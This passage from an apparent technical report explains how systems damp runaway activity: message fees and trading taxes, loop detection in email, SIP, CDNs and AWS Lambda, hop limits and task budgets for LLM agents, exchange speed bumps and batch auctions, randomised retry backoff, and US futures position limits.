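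The pattern suggests that who pays matters most. The Canadian and Italian fees fell heavily on firms that supplied liquidity, while Oslo's exemptions spared many of them. The threshold alone cannot explain the difference, because Oslo's was stricter than Italy's, at 70 messages per trade instead of 100. India's exchange was addressing a specific problem, an overloaded system, and charged for every message that added to the load. The regulator's exemptions made its fee easy for traders to avoid. This explanation is plausible but far from proven, because the five fees differ in several ways at once.

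### Volatility and crashes

The evidence on volatility is more limited. Jørgensen and colleagues measured price changes over ten-minute intervals and found no significant difference between high-ratio and low-ratio stocks. Volatility in Oslo fell slightly relative to that of the same shares on other exchanges, but the statistical evidence was weak. Malinova and colleagues, and Friederich and Payne, used volatility mainly to adjust their other estimates.

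None of the Canadian, Italian or Norwegian studies measured crash risk. Severe crashes may be years apart, so comparing a few months before and after a fee could hardly have measured it. The closest result is from an earlier version of the Indian paper, *When do regulatory hurdles work?* (2017), which reports that the exchange's fee reduced liquidity risk, broadly the danger that liquidity disappears when traders need it. Someone choosing a message fee to prevent crashes would therefore be relying mostly on evidence from ordinary trading days.

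### Taxes on trades

A transaction tax charges for completed trades instead of messages. The economist James Tobin proposed one for currency trading in the 1970s. Its main appeal is that the same small rate costs short-term traders far more than long-term investors. At 0.1% on each purchase and each sale, an investor who holds shares for ten years pays an average of 0.02% a year, while a trader who buys and sells the same amount every day for 250 trading days pays 50% of that amount. If short-term traders mostly chase price movements, driving them out should lower the gain.

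But market makers are short-term traders too. For the 60 largest companies in the Canadian study, trades took place an average of 2.3 basis points from the middle of the spread. A market maker who bought and sold $10,000 of shares at those prices would earn $4.60, before any losses. A 0.2% tax on the purchase would cost $20. The effect on volatility therefore depends on whether the tax drives out more of the traders who buy as prices rise and sell as they fall, or more of those who take the other side of their trades.

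France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in large French companies in August 2012, with an exemption for market making. *Sand in the Chips?* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2014) examined the tax's average impact and the roles of high-frequency market makers and institutions. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Colliard and Hoffmann's 2017 paper found that the tax reduced liquidity and did not improve market quality. An exemption may not fully protect market makers if the tax drives away their customers. A tax can also send trading abroad, as Sweden's did in the 1980s, when much Swedish trading moved to London.

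Some supporters accept lower liquidity as a goal. In 2013 Italy began to tax orders that traders changed or cancelled within half a second, at 0.02% of their value once a trader passed a threshold. The tax on a €10,000 order is €2, which is 200 times the lowest charge under the 2012 fee. Tax Research UK's *Italy starts high frequency trading tax* (2013) welcomed the measure, arguing that the 2008 crisis had shown the harm of excess liquidity. That argument seems to confuse two meanings of liquidity. The excess before 2008 was largely in cheap credit, whereas liquidity here means the supply of waiting orders, which almost ran out in the Flash Crash.

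### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The MiFID II limit still applies, but each EU trading venue chooses its own maximum. France still has its transaction tax and raised the rate to 0.4% in April 2025.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India changed the country's ratio rules with a circular, *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026), which took effect on 6 April 2026. The circular builds on a 2020 framework from the National Stock Exchange. That framework also covers the ordinary share market, where traders had sent more messages after the exchange's first fee. It includes orders under liquidity enhancement schemes, through which exchanges reward firms for supplying quotes.

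NSE's *Revision of order to trade ratio framework* (2026) widens the exemption for options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. An option order is exempt if its price is within 40% of the last traded price or within 20 rupees of it, whichever range is wider. If an option last traded at 100 rupees, orders between 60 and 140 rupees are exempt. If it last traded at 10 rupees, every order up to 30 rupees is exempt. Indian traders avoided the regulator's earlier fee by moving their orders inside a 1% band, so the new limit will probably affect few of them.

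## Stopping endless message loops: hop limits and loop detection

Suppose Ana emails Ben just before she goes on holiday, and both have switched on automatic replies because they will be away. Ben's responder sends a notice that he is away, Ana's responder replies to it, and the two programs keep answering each other until someone stops them. If each reply takes 30 seconds, they send 2,880 messages a day. A rate limit would slow the exchange but not end it, because each message would still trigger exactly one more. The loop has a gain of 1, so the total number of messages can grow without limit.

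Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, gives two main rules against message loops. First, an automatic reply should carry the label "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" in its header, the block of technical information that travels with a message, and responders should not answer messages with that label. Second, a responder should keep a list of the people it has answered and not send them the same notice again for several days, seven by default. The second rule ends a loop even if both programs leave out the label. If Ana writes to Ben and both have responders on, Ben's responder replies to Ana, hers replies to that notice, and Ben's then finds Ana on its list and stops, ending the exchange after three messages.

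The standard for email transfer (Klensin, 2008) prevents a similar loop among failure notices. A server that cannot deliver a message must send its notice with an empty return address. No server may send a notice about a message whose return address is empty, so a failed notice cannot cause another.

### Counting steps and recognising repeats

Forwarding can create loops too, for example when a misconfigured server sends a message back to the server it came from. The usual remedy is a hop limit, a counter in the message that decreases each time the message is forwarded. When it reaches zero, servers stop forwarding the message. Alternatively, the message can carry a record of the servers it has passed through, so that a server can recognise it if it returns.

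The table compares checks used for internet packets, email, internet phone calls and web requests. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) sets up internet phone calls, and servers called proxies forward its requests. Content delivery networks (CDNs) are companies that serve copies of websites from servers near users.

| Check | What it counts or records | Who checks it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
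| Time-to-live (internet packets) | Steps remaining | Every router | At zero, the router discards the packet |
| "Received" lines (email) | Servers passed so far, one line each | The receiving server | The server rejects the message, normally at 100 lines or more |
| Auto-Submitted (email) | Whether a program sent the message | The recipient's responder | The message arrives but gets no automatic reply |
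| Max-Forwards (SIP) | Steps remaining, 70 by recommendation | Every proxy | At zero, the proxy returns a "Too Many Hops" error |
| CDN-Loop (web requests) | Names of the networks passed | Each network, looking for its own name | The network can end the loop, but the standard prescribes no particular response |

If three networks forward a request in a circle, a list of the networks it has visited reveals the loop after three steps. A hop counter with a limit of 100 stops the request only after 33 full circuits. But the counter also stops chains that never repeat, which the list would miss, such as a task that each agent hands to a newly created copy of itself.

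Klensin calls counting "Received" lines "an effective, although rarely optimal" method of detecting loops. Youngman (2007), in *More intelligent mail loop detection*, describes a false positive. A faulty server had repeatedly added its own line to some messages before they left the loop, and Youngman's server then rejected them for having too many lines. He asked whether his server could instead check if it had received the same message before. That would require each message to have a unique identifier and the server to store the identifiers it has seen.

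Counting "Received" lines would not have stopped Ana's and Ben's responders, because every reply is a new message and its count starts again. An early draft of the Auto-Submitted label from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, included a loop count for mail between programs. A revision changed the count from falling to rising, which moved the check from the sender to the recipient and let each recipient apply its own limit. The version that Moore published has no count.

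Recording the name of each network a request passes through also has weaknesses. Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan (2019), in *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)*, explain that the CDN-Loop header, which holds these names, works only if every server along the way preserves it. The networks needed a new header because some servers switch off features when they see Via, the existing header for recording a request's path. Anyone can write a CDN-Loop header, so a network that trusts it without checking could reject a valid request because someone had forged the network's name in it.

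### How branching defeats a hop limit

A hop limit bounds the length of a chain but not the number of chains. If each message triggers three more, five generations produce

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 messages.

If each message triggers three more, a hop limit of five allows 363 messages after the first, and a limit of ten allows 88,572. Doubling the limit multiplies the traffic by 244, even though no message is more than ten hops from the first.

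SIP was vulnerable to message amplification because one address can forward a call to several destinations at once, such as a person's desk phone and mobile. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that uses two servers with two addresses each. Every address forwards to both addresses on the other server, so one request becomes two, then four, then eight. By the recommended limit of 70 hops, the total is 2⁷¹ − 1 requests, or about 2.4 billion trillion.

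Engineers tried a version of the attack at a test event, with more servers and a hop limit of at most 20. A handful of messages made the servers flood one another with messages. The engineers let the attack run for several hours, during which a few servers restarted and then rejoined it. They calculated that it would have finished in just under ten days; with a hop limit of 70, it would have taken trillions of years.

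The repair has two parts. First, a proxy that forwards a request to more than one destination must make sure the request is not looping. The recommended method is to attach a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the fields that determine where the request goes next. If the request returns and the fingerprint is the same, the proxy rejects it. If the fingerprint has changed, the request has come back with a new destination, which SIP engineers call a spiral, so the proxy lets it continue.

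In the four-address attack, this check cuts the total to 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 requests, because every branch runs out of new addresses within four steps. But more addresses allow longer paths without a repeat. If three addresses each forward to all three, the total is 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 requests, and if ten addresses each forward to all ten, it is 9,864,100.

The second part of the repair is a number called Max-Breadth, with a recommended starting value of 60. A proxy divides it among the requests it sends out, so two branches might get 30 each. A request with a value of 1 can try only one destination at a time. When a branch finishes, its share becomes available again, so Max-Breadth limits how many branches are active at once but not the total number. If 60 requests finished every second, the ten-address attack would still last about 46 hours, but operators would at least have time to find and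 disable the addresses.

Sparks and colleagues considered two stricter rules. A lower hop limit would have shrunk the attack but might have stopped genuine calls from reaching distant destinations. Not returning the shares of finished branches would have capped the total at the starting value, but some feared it would break existing systems. A new platform for AI agents has fewer old systems to protect, so it could adopt the second rule from the start.

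### Recursive calls in cloud services

Amazon's cloud service AWS Lambda runs a customer's code, called a function, whenever a chosen event occurs. In *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande give the example of a function that takes orders from one queue and should send the results to another. A wrong setting sends the results back to the first queue, where each one triggers the function again.

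Lambda detects such loops by attaching a header that contains a code for the function and the number of times the same original event has caused it to run. This combines a path record with a counter, so a long chain of different functions can continue unless one function keeps returning and reaches the limit. AWS (2023) introduced the check with a limit of 16 calls, and AWS (2026) extended it to all of its commercial regions.

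According to AWS's current guide, *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, Lambda misses loops that pass through some other services, including the database DynamoDB, or through functions that use old versions of AWS's software libraries. When Lambda stops a loop, a monitoring metric records it at once, but the email warning can take up to 3.5 hours. Customers who use recursion on purpose can turn loop detection off.

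Stopping a loop can also block messages that aren't part of it. When a function receives messages in a batch, Lambda applies the highest count among them to the whole batch, so one looping message can block the nine others in a batch of ten. A loop that branches can also still run many times, because each message carries its own count. If a faulty function wrote two messages to its own queue on every run, and Lambda handled them one at a time, the function could run 65,535 times before every branch reached a count of 16.

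### Turn caps, recursion limits and task identifiers for LLM agents

Developers can apply similar limits to LLM agents. A turn cap limits how many times an agent may call its language model in one run. A recursion limit caps the steps or nested calls within a run. A task identifier is a label that stays with a piece of work as agents pass it on.

A turn cap will stop an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool. It may not stop two agents that keep answering each other, because each incoming message can start a new run. With a cap of 20, one agent might use five turns to write to another, which uses five to reply. The first agent then starts again from zero. Ana's and Ben's responders had the same problem with "Received" lines. To prevent such a loop, the platform has to attach the count to the task and carry it into every reply.

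Turn caps and hop limits also multiply the number of model calls a task can make. If each agent passes its work to three others and the hop limit is five, there can be 364 runs, including the first. At 20 turns each, they make 7,280 model calls. A total budget for the task, such as 200 calls, prevents this. If the first agent uses 20, it can give each of its three helpers 60 of the remaining 180. However the helpers divide their shares, the whole task cannot use more than 200.

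LLM agents often rewrite what they pass on, which makes repeats harder to recognise. "Check this invoice" may come back as "Please verify the attached bill", which no longer matches a fingerprint of the original text. The platform can keep the task identifier and hop count in a header that its own software copies and the model cannot edit. Moore takes a similar precaution with email, saying that an automatic reply may start its subject line with "Auto:" but that other software should not rely on this as evidence that a program sent it.

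A record of agents' names, on the other hand, could block legitimate work, as when a reviewer returns a draft to its writer. SIP's distinction between loops and spirals suggests recording the version of the work along with the names. A writer that receives a draft with new comments can continue, while one that receives the same version and the same request is probably in a loop. Two agents could still exchange trivial edits forever, creating a new version each time, so the hop limit is still necessary.

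All of these checks fail if a gateway between two systems removes the header or resets the count. Sparks and colleagues warn that calls can lose their history when they pass from SIP into the ordinary telephone network and back. Some gateways remove the history on purpose, to hide each side from the other, and if a loop contains two of these, neither can detect it. An LLM agent that reads a task on one platform and forwards it by email to another could create the same gap. A rate limit at the gateway can at least slow the loop until the organisations involved agree on who enforces a shared counter.

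### Setting the limit from observed chains

An operator can base the hop limit on records of completed work. The operator first logs the length of each chain without stopping any, as in the test mode for route flap damping, and then removes the chains that were loops, since they would push the limit up. Suppose 10,000 genuine tasks remain, and the longest took 19 steps. The table compares three possible limits, using invented figures for the tasks.

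| Hop limit | Genuine tasks cut off | Most messages in a loop without branching | Most messages if each triggers two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 8 | 510 |
| 14 | 10 | 14 | 32,766 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | about 67 million |

Without branching, 25 is the best of the three limits. It lets a loop send only 17 more messages than a limit of 8 would, and it avoids cutting off 100 genuine tasks. Email can use a threshold of 100 for the same reason. None of the 10,000 past tasks took more than 25 steps, so the operator can be about 95% confident that the true share of such tasks is below 3 in 10,000, as long as future tasks resemble past ones.

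With branching, none of the three limits is satisfactory, because even the strictest allows 510 messages and cuts off 1% of genuine tasks. The operator can instead keep the limit of 25 and use the same records to set a total message budget. If the largest genuine task used 140 messages, a budget of 300 would cap the worst case and leave room for larger tasks.

The operator also has to decide what happens to a task when it reaches the limit. If the platform saves the work and notifies a person, that person can give a long task more steps without raising the limit for everyone. The notice must not trigger an automatic reply, and the saved work must not go anywhere that restarts it. AWS warns that sending a stopped event back to the resource that triggers the function can create another loop.

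Before relying on the limit, the operator can start a harmless loop and send it through every gateway. If the hop count restarts anywhere, the limit will not stop a real loop that passes through that point. The operator also needs to remeasure the chain lengths whenever the agents change, since a new model may delegate more often than the old one.

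## Slowing and staggering actions: speed bumps, random delays and batch auctions

Hop limits and message budgets cap how many messages agents can send, but agents that stay within them can still all act at the same moment. A damper that changes the timing of actions can aim either to remove the reward for reacting a few microseconds (millionths of a second) before everyone else or to stop many agents from acting at once. People often confuse these two aims.

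A rule can slow orders without staggering them. Suppose 1,000 trading programs react to the same news within a millisecond. If the exchange holds every order for 350 microseconds, the orders still arrive within a millisecond of one another. If it holds an auction every tenth of a second, a tiny lead becomes almost worthless, but all 1,000 orders take effect together. If each program waits a random time of up to a minute, about 17 orders arrive per second.

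### Races measured in microseconds

When news changes a share's value, market makers hurry to update their prices, and other fast traders try to snipe them by trading at the old prices first. In the earlier example, sniping cost a slow market maker 0.40 a share. Even if it were as fast as each of four snipers, its cancellation would have only a one-in-five chance of arriving first, so it would still lose 0.32 a share on average and have to widen its spread to cover the loss.

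Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The messages covered FTSE 350 companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

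Each share in the FTSE 100, which contains the largest companies, had about one race a minute. Aquilina and colleagues found that races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of all wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races together act like a 0.5 basis point tax on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They also estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%, though this is a projection from continuous trading and has not been measured in a redesigned market.

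### IEX's equal delay

IEX, a US stock exchange, sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre. Markets Media, a trade publication, says this delays them by 350 microseconds. Suppose a pension fund places an order on IEX to buy shares at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on US exchanges, currently 100.05. Prices on the other exchanges then fall by 0.20. A fast trader notices and tries to sell to the fund at 100.05. While the trader's order is in the coil, IEX's own computers receive the new prices without this delay and lower the fund's order to 99.85, so the trader can't sell to the fund at the old price.

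The delay protects orders that IEX reprices automatically, but not a market maker's fixed-price orders, because the market maker's cancellation goes through the same coil as the sniper's order. *Order protection through delayed messaging* (Aldrich et al., 2017) models IEX's design and predicts that it makes prices more accurate and lowers transaction costs but raises queuing costs.

When IEX became a national exchange in 2016, it moved stocks to exchange trading in alphabetical order. This created a natural experiment, since a company's initials have little to do with how its shares trade. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, compared stocks before and after the change and with stocks still waiting for it. Trading costs fell on average, and fell more in stocks that had already traded heavily on IEX. Losses to better-informed or faster traders also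 fell. Prices absorbed information better on average, but in the stocks with heavy IEX trading, successive price changes became more closely related, which can mean prices were adjusting more slowly. Zhu (2022), in a dissertation on the same phase-in, also found better liquidity across the market and less sniping.

The delay may not be the only cause of the improvement. Once IEX became an exchange, US rules required other venues to take account of its displayed prices, and Hu suggests that a lower risk of one order sweeping through several venues at once may explain some of the change. Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* (2018) adds that IEX's contribution to price discovery remained small and that a separate comparison involving 28 stocks showed no change in market quality.

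US rules also limit the length of such delays by requiring exchanges to give immediate access to their displayed prices. SEC staff guidance treats deliberate delays of less than one millisecond as too short to break that requirement.

### TSX Alpha's selective delay

In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds on almost all orders, according to Wealth Professional's *TSX Alpha is under scrutiny from Australian academics*. The exchange exempted "Post Only" orders, which can join the order book but cannot trade immediately against an order already there. Market makers use these orders to post their prices.

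Suppose a broker wants to buy 3,000 shares at $20.00, with 2,000 on offer at another exchange and 1,000 at Alpha. The broker sends both orders together. The 2,000 shares trade at once, and a fast market maker on Alpha sees this and guesses that more buying is coming. It withdraws its 1,000 shares and offers them at $20.01. When the broker's Alpha order emerges from the delay a millisecond or two later, the broker has to pay the higher price, which adds $10 to the total. In a statement carried by Markets Media, NEO, a rival exchange, describes this withdrawal of quotes as a way for high-frequency traders to profit at investors' expense.

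With a fixed delay, the broker could send the Alpha order early so that both orders arrived together. The random delay prevents the broker from timing this exactly. Alpha later switched to a fixed delay of one millisecond (TSX, 2023).

Researchers disagree about the effect on the wider market. In *The Value of a Millisecond*, Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found that the redesign raised the profits of fast liquidity suppliers on Alpha at the expense of other suppliers and of overall market quality. The harm was concentrated in stocks where a supplier was most likely to lose money straight after a trade. In the 2016 version, they reported that costs rose across the market for traders who needed to trade immediately. The explanation is that if suppliers on Alpha can avoid the riskiest trades, suppliers elsewhere receive more of them. At the Canadian regulator's request, Foley extended the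 data from three months to a year.

The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) found no evidence that the same Alpha redesign changed trading costs across the market. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) contrasts the two studies and calls the evidence on exchange speed bumps mixed. Neither study could fully isolate the delay's effect, because Alpha changed its fees at the same time.

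### Random delays and duplicate orders

Currency platforms have also used deliberate delays. *Order protection through delayed messaging* names EBS and Thomson Reuters among the venues with fixed or random ones. Suppose a platform delays each order by a random time between 0 and 3 milliseconds, with every value equally likely. Trader A reacts 0.1 milliseconds before trader B. Without the delay, A always wins. With it, B wins if its delay is shorter than A's by more than 0.1 milliseconds, which happens with probability

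½ × (1 − 0.1/3)² ≈ 0.47.

A therefore wins only 53 times in 100. If A led by a whole millisecond, it would still win 78 times in 100, so the range of the delay has to be much larger than the differences in speed it is meant to hide.

A platform can also batch orders. The first order opens a window of, say, 3 milliseconds, and when the window closes, the platform processes everything inside it in random order. A and B would then each win half the time.

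Random delays and random ordering both give traders a reason to send duplicate orders. A single order with a random delay between 0 and D waits D/2 on average. If a trader sends n copies, the first to get through waits only D/(n + 1) on average, and the trader needs only that one.

| Copies sent | Average wait of the fastest copy | Chance of beating one order from an equally fast rival |
|---|---|---|
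| 1 | D/2 | 50% |
| 2 | D/3 | 67% |
| 4 | D/5 | 80% |
| 9 | D/10 | 90% |

The last column follows from symmetry. With four copies against one, each of the five orders is equally likely to come out first, so the trader who sent four has a four-in-five chance of being first. The extra copies cost that trader little if they are cancelled automatically when nothing is left to buy. If all 100 traders on a platform send four copies each, nobody gains an advantage, but the platform has to handle 400 orders instead of 100.

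Traders have sent duplicate messages even where delays were not deliberately randomized. *Libra* (Mavroudis and Melton, 2019) describes participants at a US futures exchange who sent a copy of every message through each of the three entry computers they could use, hoping one would be less busy.

Mavroudis and Melton call an exchange fair with respect to time if a slower trader never has more than an even chance of beating a faster one to the same opportunity. Duplicates violate this condition. If B sends four copies in the 3-millisecond example, it beats A about 77% of the time despite reacting later. Mavroudis and Melton tested their rule, Libra, on a live currency venue with over 5,000 users at 900 firms. They report that it reduced sniping and had little effect on existing trading strategies, though Melton worked for Refinitiv, the company behind the venue.

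The simplest fix is to draw one random delay for each participant in each window and apply it to all of that participant's orders. Searching for duplicate orders is less effective, because a trader can make each copy slightly different. As with token buckets, the limit of one draw has to apply to each owner, not each account.

### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that continuous trading itself creates the race for speed. They propose replacing it with auctions held at short intervals, for example every tenth of a second. Traders submit orders that others cannot see, and at the end of each interval the exchange executes all trades at the single price where supply meets demand.

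Suppose a market maker's offer to sell 1,000 shares at 100.10 is waiting when news raises their value to 100.50. If the news comes 40 milliseconds into the 100-millisecond interval, the market maker has 60 milliseconds to change its price. A sniper who is 10 microseconds faster gains an advantage only if the news comes so late that the sniper can still act before the auction but the market maker can't. That window lasts 10 microseconds, one ten-thousandth of the interval.

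A batch auction gives the market maker some protection even if it misses the deadline to cancel its quote. Suppose five traders each try to buy the 1,000 shares it is offering at 100.10. They want 5,000 shares in total, so they have to outbid one another, and the price rises towards 100.50. In continuous trading, the fastest of them would buy all the shares at 100.10. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2020) contrasts this with a selective speed bump, which also gives liquidity suppliers time to cancel but does not make snipers compete on price.

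An investor whose order arrives at a random time waits 50 milliseconds on average. In return, buy and sell orders from the same interval can offset each other. If traders send orders to sell 1,000 shares and buy 900, the auction only has to match the remaining 100 with buy orders already waiting. In continuous trading, the sell orders might push the price down before the buy orders arrive.

### Whether short delays prevent crashes

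The main results of the IEX and Alpha studies concern trading costs, adverse selection and price discovery, not crashes. Most of the fall in prices on 6 May 2010 took several minutes, nearly a million times as long as IEX's delay. The Stop Logic pause lasted 14,000 times as long as that delay and, unlike a speed bump, stopped trading. In the earlier example of a disturbance that grows at a rate of half its current size per minute, a 3-millisecond delay adds about 2 milliseconds to the 83-second doubling time.

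A short delay could matter more in a very fast loop. If programs react to one another every 10 microseconds, adding a 350-microsecond delay makes each round 36 times as long. A hundred rounds would then take 36 milliseconds instead of one, which might give an automatic circuit breaker time to act but would still be too fast for a person to intervene.

Batch auctions do not automatically lower the gain either. If each auction's fall causes selling in the next one with a gain of 0.6, an initial fall of 2% still grows towards 5%, getting more than 99% of the way there within a second. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues reasonably predict that deeper order books would make markets "less vulnerable to mini flash crashes". They also argue that batching allows for the limits of computers, whereas continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

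Cheaper liquidity is probably the best reason to expect some benefit. If removing speed races reduced the price impact of each sale by 17%, a gain of 0.6 would fall to about 0.5, and the 2% shock would cause a total fall of 4% instead of 5%. But Aquilina and colleagues' 17% estimate is for the cost of liquidity on ordinary trading days. The improvement could disappear in a crash, when it is most needed, because market makers may withdraw for reasons unrelated to sniping, such as distrust of their data.

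### How routers fall into step

Preventing simultaneous action usually takes much longer and more varied delays than exchanges use. The classic study is Floyd and Jacobson's *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (1994). In 1988, they noticed that routers at their laboratory, which each sent a message every 120 seconds, had begun sending them all at the same time within hours of restarting after a failure.

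This happened because each router started its next countdown only after it had sent its own message and processed any that arrived in the meantime. When two routers' messages overlapped, each had to handle both, so they finished together and restarted their timers at the same moment. The extra work also made their cycle longer than a single router's, so the pair drifted later and later until its messages overlapped with those of a third router, which joined the group. Larger groups have more messages to process, so they drift faster and the remaining routers join them sooner.

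Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 routers whose timers averaged 121 seconds and varied randomly by up to 0.1 seconds either way. Each message took 0.11 seconds of work. The routers started at random times, and in one run they were all synchronized after about a day. In another run with the same settings, synchronized groups of up to five routers formed but broke up again.

As routers are added, their messages change abruptly from scattered to synchronised. In a simplified mathematical version of the model, this happens at about nine routers when the random variation is 0.11 seconds either way, and at about 22 when it is 0.3 seconds. Floyd and Jacobson warn that these calculations explain the pattern but do not predict exact numbers. Still, a test with eight agents could look safe even though adding a ninth would synchronise them all.

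They advise making the random variation at least ten times the processing time. Here that means 1.1 seconds either way, less than 1% of the cycle. It is even safer to draw each wait at random from 0.5 to 1.5 times the average, or about 60 to 180 seconds. Neither choice changes the average number of messages.

Another option is to run the timer independently of the work, so that processing a message never delays the next countdown. This stops routers from drifting into step, but routers that start together after a power cut will stay together. Synchronisation also depends on the network's shape. Routers in a ring all have two neighbours and the same amount of work, so they can stay in step. In a star, the central router handles more messages than the others, and its longer cycle tends to break the pattern.

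The harm that synchronised routers did in practice is less clear. In May 1992, Floyd and Jacobson sent runs of 1,000 test messages from Berkeley and other sites across the internet. On routes to Harvard and MIT, at least 3% disappeared, and on a route to MIT the losses recurred every 90 seconds. Messages were lost because a group of routers could not forward traffic while they processed large routing updates. A software change fixed this, but nobody established whether the updates had been synchronised.

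Agents can also synchronize by following the same clock. Floyd and Jacobson cite network traffic peaks on the hour and half-hour, including one from people downloading the latest weather map. Simulated LLM traders that all decide at the start of each round can bunch together in the same way. Adding a random offset to each agent's schedule prevents this, provided the agents do not later copy one another's timing.

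### Spreading out retries

Failures can also synchronise agents. Floyd and Jacobson mention an early version of the Sprite operating system in which computers checked with a file server every 30 seconds. When the server came back after a failure, many of them tried to reconnect on the same timeouts, which substantially delayed the recovery.

The standard remedy is exponential backoff with jitter. With exponential backoff, an agent doubles its wait after each failed attempt, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8, which reduces the number of attempts. Jitter spreads out the remaining attempts by adding randomness to the wait.

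Suppose 1,000 agents lose contact with a server at the same moment, and the server can handle bursts of 100 requests and rejects the rest. With exponential backoff but no jitter, all 1,000 retry after 1 second and 100 succeed. The other 900 retry together 2 seconds later, and another 100 succeed. The last 100 succeed on the tenth retry, 1,023 seconds (about 17 minutes) after the failure, and the server is idle for nearly all of that time.

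Suppose each agent instead waits a random time between zero and the current limit. When the limit is 1 second, the server still receives about 1,000 requests a second, far more than it can handle if its capacity is 100 a second. By the fifth retry, when the limit is 16 seconds, the load would be about 60 a second even if no agent had succeeded earlier. Most agents should therefore get through within about half a minute. This works without any information about how many agents are waiting, because the limit keeps doubling until the requests are spread out enough for the server to handle.

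A small amount of jitter is not enough. If all 1,000 agents wait 8 seconds plus or minus 0.1, their requests arrive at 5,000 a second. As a rough guide, the range should be at least the number of agents divided by the server's capacity:

1,000 / 100 = 10 seconds.

Doubling that to 20 seconds allows for some requests bunching together by chance. The operator also needs to cap the wait, perhaps at a minute, so that agents soon detect that the server has recovered, and to cap the number of retries so that agents stop retrying a request that can never succeed. If there are too many agents to spread over one minute, the server has to limit how many requests it admits.

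Random waits are vulnerable to duplicates, just as random order delays are. An agent that starts four copies of a request will, on average, make its first attempt a fifth of the way through the range of waits instead of halfway. The server can prevent this by giving each owner one place in the queue. Waiting also makes information older, which can destabilise a correcting loop, so each agent should check whether its request is still needed before sending it again.

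## Capping size: position limits and pre-trade checks

Random waits spread agents' actions over time but don't limit the size of each action. An agent that sells a million contracts after waiting can still severely disrupt a market. A position limit caps how much one participant may hold, and therefore how much it can sell at once. A pre-trade check works earlier and faster, blocking an order before it reaches the exchange.

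### How a US futures limit works

The CFTC limits speculators' positions in 25 commodity futures and in contracts linked to them. These limits do not cover stock-index futures such as the E-mini. The strictest limits apply in the spot month, when a contract expires and the seller may have to deliver the goods. A trader who holds most of the contracts at that point can demand more grain or metal than sellers can find, and then set the price.

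Spot month limits are therefore based on deliverable supply, the amount that could realistically reach the delivery points in time. According to the CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives*, each limit is at or below 25% of estimated deliverable supply. The limit for corn is 1,200 contracts of 5,000 bushels each, which implies an estimate of at least 4,800 contracts, or 24 million bushels. Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives* explains that the estimates start from data supplied by the exchange that lists the contract. The CFTC verified the figures, which matters because the exchange earns fees from trading.

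| Contract | Spot month limit (contracts) | Federal limit at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 1,200 | 57,800 |
| Soybeans | 1,200 | 27,300 |
| Chicago wheat | 1,200 | 19,300 |
| Live cattle | 600, then 300, then 200 as expiry nears | None |
| Gold | 6,000 | None |
| Crude oil | 6,000, then 5,000, then 4,000 | None |
| Natural gas | 2,000 | None |

These levels appear to be current. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Appendix E to Part 150* (2021), showed no amendment after January 2021 when checked in June 2026.

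Outside the spot month, federal limits apply only to nine farm contracts, and the yardstick changes to open interest, the number of contracts outstanding. The usual formula allows 10% of the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5% of the rest. Working backwards from corn's 57,800 gives an open interest of about 2.16 million:

5,000 + 0.025 × (2,162,000 − 50,000) = 57,800.

The limit is thus about 2.7% of the market, and 38 unrelated traders could hold every contract without any of them breaking it.

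Position limits apply to a trader's net position, purchases minus sales, but in the spot month the CFTC counts contracts that end in delivery separately from those that end in a cash payment based on the price. A trader may hold 1,200 corn contracts of each type but cannot offset one type against the other. Otherwise, someone could buy up the deliverable contracts to raise the price and profit from the cash-settled ones.

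For cash-settled natural gas, the cap of 2,000 contracts applies separately at each exchange, with another 2,000 allowed in swaps, which are private contracts whose payments follow a price. Three exchanges listed cash-settled natural gas contracts when the rule appeared. A trader with no deliverable contracts can claim a higher limit of 10,000 at each exchange and 10,000 in swaps, or 40,000 in all, which is 20 times the figure in the table. In 2006, the hedge fund Amaranth used a gap between exchanges by moving its natural gas positions from one to another.

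### Hedgers and softer thresholds

Limits target speculation, so businesses that use futures to protect themselves can exceed them. Suppose a grain store holds 10 million bushels of corn and sells 2,000 contracts. If corn falls by 50 cents, the store loses $5 million on its grain and gains $5 million on the futures. To qualify as a hedge, the position must substitute for a transaction in the physical goods, reduce a price risk of the business, and arise from a possible change in the value of what the business owns, owes or provides.

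The CFTC's rule lists common hedges that qualify automatically under the federal limits, though the trader still has to apply to the exchange. If the exchange approves an application for an unusual hedge, the CFTC has ten business days to object. A business with a sudden need can exceed the limit first and apply within five business days. This flexibility is sensible, but it exempts some of the largest positions in a market from the ordinary cap.

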